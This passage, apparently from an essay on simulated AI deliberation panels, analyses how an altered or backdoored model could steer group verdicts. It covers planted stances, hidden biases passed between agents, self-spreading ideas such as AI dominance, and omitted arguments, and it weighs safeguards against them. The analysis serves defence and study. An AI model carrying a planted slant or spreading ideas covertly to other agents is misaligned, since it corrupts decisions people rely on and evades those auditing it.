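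A more capable model may influence a group without any such training. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 agents exchanged meaningless labels until they agreed on one. Each model in a group started with its own label. In all seven model families, the groups most often settled on the strongest model's label. There was no clear winner when three models of similar size from different families competed, as their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time. The agents had no reason to defend a meaningless label, so the effect may be weaker for moral opinions. But *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) also found very unequal influence when different models discussed their opinions. An operator would be wise to choose models of similar ability.

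The number of seats a model holds also affects how much it can persuade other participants. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), a minority that never changed its choice converted the whole population once it reached a critical size. The minority had to be larger when the model already favoured the existing convention. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that models were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other participant shared it. Small debate groups should therefore not place one deliberator among several that run on the same rival model.

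Other evidence also suggests that $g$ is small. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* gave agents an argument against their position on the nuclear reactors and varied only its stated source. With no source, 74.5% of GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides. When the argument was attributed to another participant, only 18.1% did. Agents from all six models discounted arguments from peers, though the share that still switched ranged from 10% to 57% across models.

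Qian found little persuasion in two-member committees whose models came from different developers. Members changed their chosen option in 4.8% of turns, compared with 4.1% when both ran on the same model. Mixing models had a larger effect on how often members reported disagreement. When instructed to be hostile, members of mixed committees reported mild disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% in single-model committees.

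Together, these results suggest that an ordinary planted stance would spread only weakly to rival models, while a model also trained to persuade could do much more damage. No experiment has tested either case in a simulated deliberation. When models discount their peers, they also discount good arguments along with planted ones.

The protection depends on labelling each speaker correctly. When the software presented the same argument as the agent's own previous turn, 81% to 93% of agents switched, depending on the model. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) also found that text had much more influence when it was labelled as the reader's own. Debate software that mixes up the speakers could therefore give an altered model far more influence.

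### Ideas that spread, and warnings against them

A planted view might also spread from agent to agent. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) set up teams of six coding agents in which one member promoted an idea and urged the others to pass it on. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. Concern for whales spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and Gemini 3 Flash agents, but the idea that AI should dominate humans spread only among the Gemini agents.

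Ideas often lost their content as they spread. In one long chain, agents kept passing on a message about the rights of AI systems after it had lost its stance on rights. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions made the agents almost completely immune to such ideas.

These findings offer limited reassurance about a moral debate. A planted moral view would probably resemble concern for whales more than a call for AI dominance, so the agents' resistance to harmful ideas might not stop it. The warning worked against messages that asked agents to copy them, but an altered farmer would just argue a case. A warning strong enough to make deliberators ignore ordinary arguments would defeat the purpose of the debate.

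A warning may be even less useful against a bias that nobody states. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, found that such a bias could pass along a chain of six agents, weakening at each step. They expect the hidden signal to work only on agents that run on the same kind of model, which is a good reason to mix models.

The operator can block all these routes for one ballot by holding it before anyone speaks. Batra and colleagues had groups of three agents, all copies of one small model, debate for twelve rounds. On factual and other questions with a reference answer, the three agents ended up equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when the agents reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. In shorter debates, discussion raised accuracy above that of the initial vote by at most about one percentage point.

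An early ballot could have a greater downside on moral questions, since people are supposed to change their minds when they hear good reasons. Publishing each model's ballots from before and after the debate would at least show whether the others had moved towards one model's position.

### Panels that supply arguments

A planted shift has less direct power if the panel produces no verdict. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* suggests using simulated debates to bring out arguments for people to consider. Over three rounds, the average number of distinct reasons a GPT-6-sol agent had given rose from 2.3 to 4.1, and 76% of agents gave reasons for both sides. The study could not check whether real Koreans would give the same reasons, because its survey data recorded only opinions.

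An altered model could still leave arguments out. Suppose each of 100 simulated deliberators has a 5% chance of raising a particular objection to factory farming. The chance that nobody raises it is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. If the altered model cuts each deliberator's chance to 0.5%, the chance that the objection never appears in the transcript rises to $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%, even though the change might hardly affect a vote.

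Mixing in an unaltered model counters an omitted objection better than it counters planted votes. The added deliberators can only dilute planted votes, but any one of them can restore the objection by raising it. If another 100 deliberators run on the unaltered model, each with the original 5% chance of raising the objection, it will appear more than 99% of the time.

The design of a deliberation may not repair a weak version of an argument. Batra and colleagues estimate that, on questions of values, the reasoning in a message accounted for 66% to 70% of its influence on other models, and the stated answer accounted for the rest. If people respond similarly, an attacker could gain a lot by weakening one side's reasoning. To counter this, human advocates for each side could rewrite their own side's case before anyone else reads it.

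Someone also has to summarize thousands of pages of debate, and an altered model given that job could leave out anything the deliberators said. Having people or a rival model write the summary, and checking it against randomly chosen transcripts, would make this harder.

This use is close to MacAskill's preference for having AI supply arguments and leave the judgment to people. But human attention again limits how much reflection is possible, which is the problem simulated deliberators were meant to solve.

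### Safeguards before and after the verdict

Human ratification blocks conclusions that most people reject, including those of human panels. A citizens' assembly in British Columbia recommended a new voting system in 2004. In a referendum the next year, 57.7% of voters supported it, but the government had required 60%. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39.1% supported it.

Ratification should require people to vote in favour, because silence is weak evidence of consent. Habermolt's users, for example, hardly ever revised what their agents submitted. Even a vote would not stop a planted conclusion that people were willing to accept, or one that the panel's arguments had made attractive. Ratification is also slow, and it lets people reject conclusions based on the same opinions the deliberation was meant to improve.

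Narrow targeting is harder if the operator saves a fixed copy of the model before revealing the questions. If the operator then draws 20 questions at random from a pool of 200, an attacker who targeted one question in the pool has a 10% chance that it will be used. But an attacker can predict the largest moral questions, and a broad slant doesn't depend on the agenda. Late disclosure also gives the public less time to object to the wording of the questions.

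Preserving the weights lets auditors examine the same model again when they have better tools, though it doesn't prevent tampering. They would also need the personas, prompts, software and original answers. A re-run won't match exactly. In the Korean experiments, asking the same survey again changed 5% to 30% of answers, depending on the model, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Auditors should therefore compare totals rather than individual answers. The main drawback is the security risk, because the weights are very valuable and the developer has to trust whoever stores them.

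Published provenance means making public the kind of training record that Forethought recommends, along with who changed the model. This makes it riskier for suppliers and employees to add anything secretly, though outsiders would still have to verify the record. Full publication could expose trade secrets or the private interviews used to build twins. Keeping the record confidential but open to auditors would avoid this, at the expense of some public scrutiny.

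Making decisions reversible limits how long a corrupted verdict lasts. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of corrupting each panel. If ten panels review a decision, the chance that the attacker corrupts at least one is about 40%. But each corrupted verdict lasts only until the next review, whereas a permanent decision by a single panel has a 5% chance of being corrupted for good. Frequent review makes long-term commitments less dependable, and some choices, such as letting a species die out, can't be reversed.

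### Easier ways to steer a panel

Someone who controls the panel may not need to alter the model. If simulated farmers support a ban 20% of the time and simulated vegans always do, replacing 10 farmers with vegans on a panel of 100 raises support by 8 percentage points. The same person could also edit the briefing, or change how the questions are worded or ordered.

Choices like these have moved results more than many of the planted shifts considered so far. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, reading short summaries of both sides' arguments moved support for the reactors by as much as 28 points. On climate technology, the share of GPT-6-sol's personas that preferred renewable energy to recycling was 12% when they had full life stories, 76% when they had only demographics, and 100% when the prompt described them simply as South Korean citizens.

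The options offered mattered just as much. Nearly all of GPT-6-sol's personas chose looser income limits on loans when the housing question offered only two options. When they could pick from the survey's full list, only 2.7% put either of those options in their top two, and 98.8% included dedicated housing supply.

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) tested 252 ways of simulating the same 85 people. The set-ups differed in the model, its settings, the personal details it was given and whether it answered questions together or separately. Set-ups that matched people well on one measure often did badly on another. Cummins then tried 66 alternative set-ups for an earlier study of simulated voters, and the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

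An operator could exploit the variation between reasonable set-ups through choices that are each defensible. If the results of such set-ups have a standard deviation of 5 points, running 20 independent ones and publishing the most favourable would add about 9 points on average.

The usual reply is that outsiders can inspect the operator's choice of personas, briefings and questions, whereas nobody can yet read a model's moral leanings from its weights. The operator can publish these choices before the first run, let opponents write their own side of the briefing, and set the question order at random. Critics can then re-run the panel with different choices and measure the effect. Committing to one set-up in advance also prevents the operator from trying 20 and reporting only the one with the most favourable result, provided nobody ran trials in secret.

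The reply only partly succeeds. Detailed interviews may be too private to publish. If critics find that two reasonable briefings produce opposite verdicts, they have shown that the result is fragile, but they can't tell which verdict is right. Cummins could rank set-ups by comparing them with human data, but no such data exist for a long reflection.

The objection gives operators today a good reason to deal with personas, briefings and wording first, since their effects are large and comparatively easy to test. The weights still matter, because a developer or data supplier with no control over a panel's personas or questions may be able to alter its model. The alteration would reach every panel that uses the model, including those whose operators have published everything.
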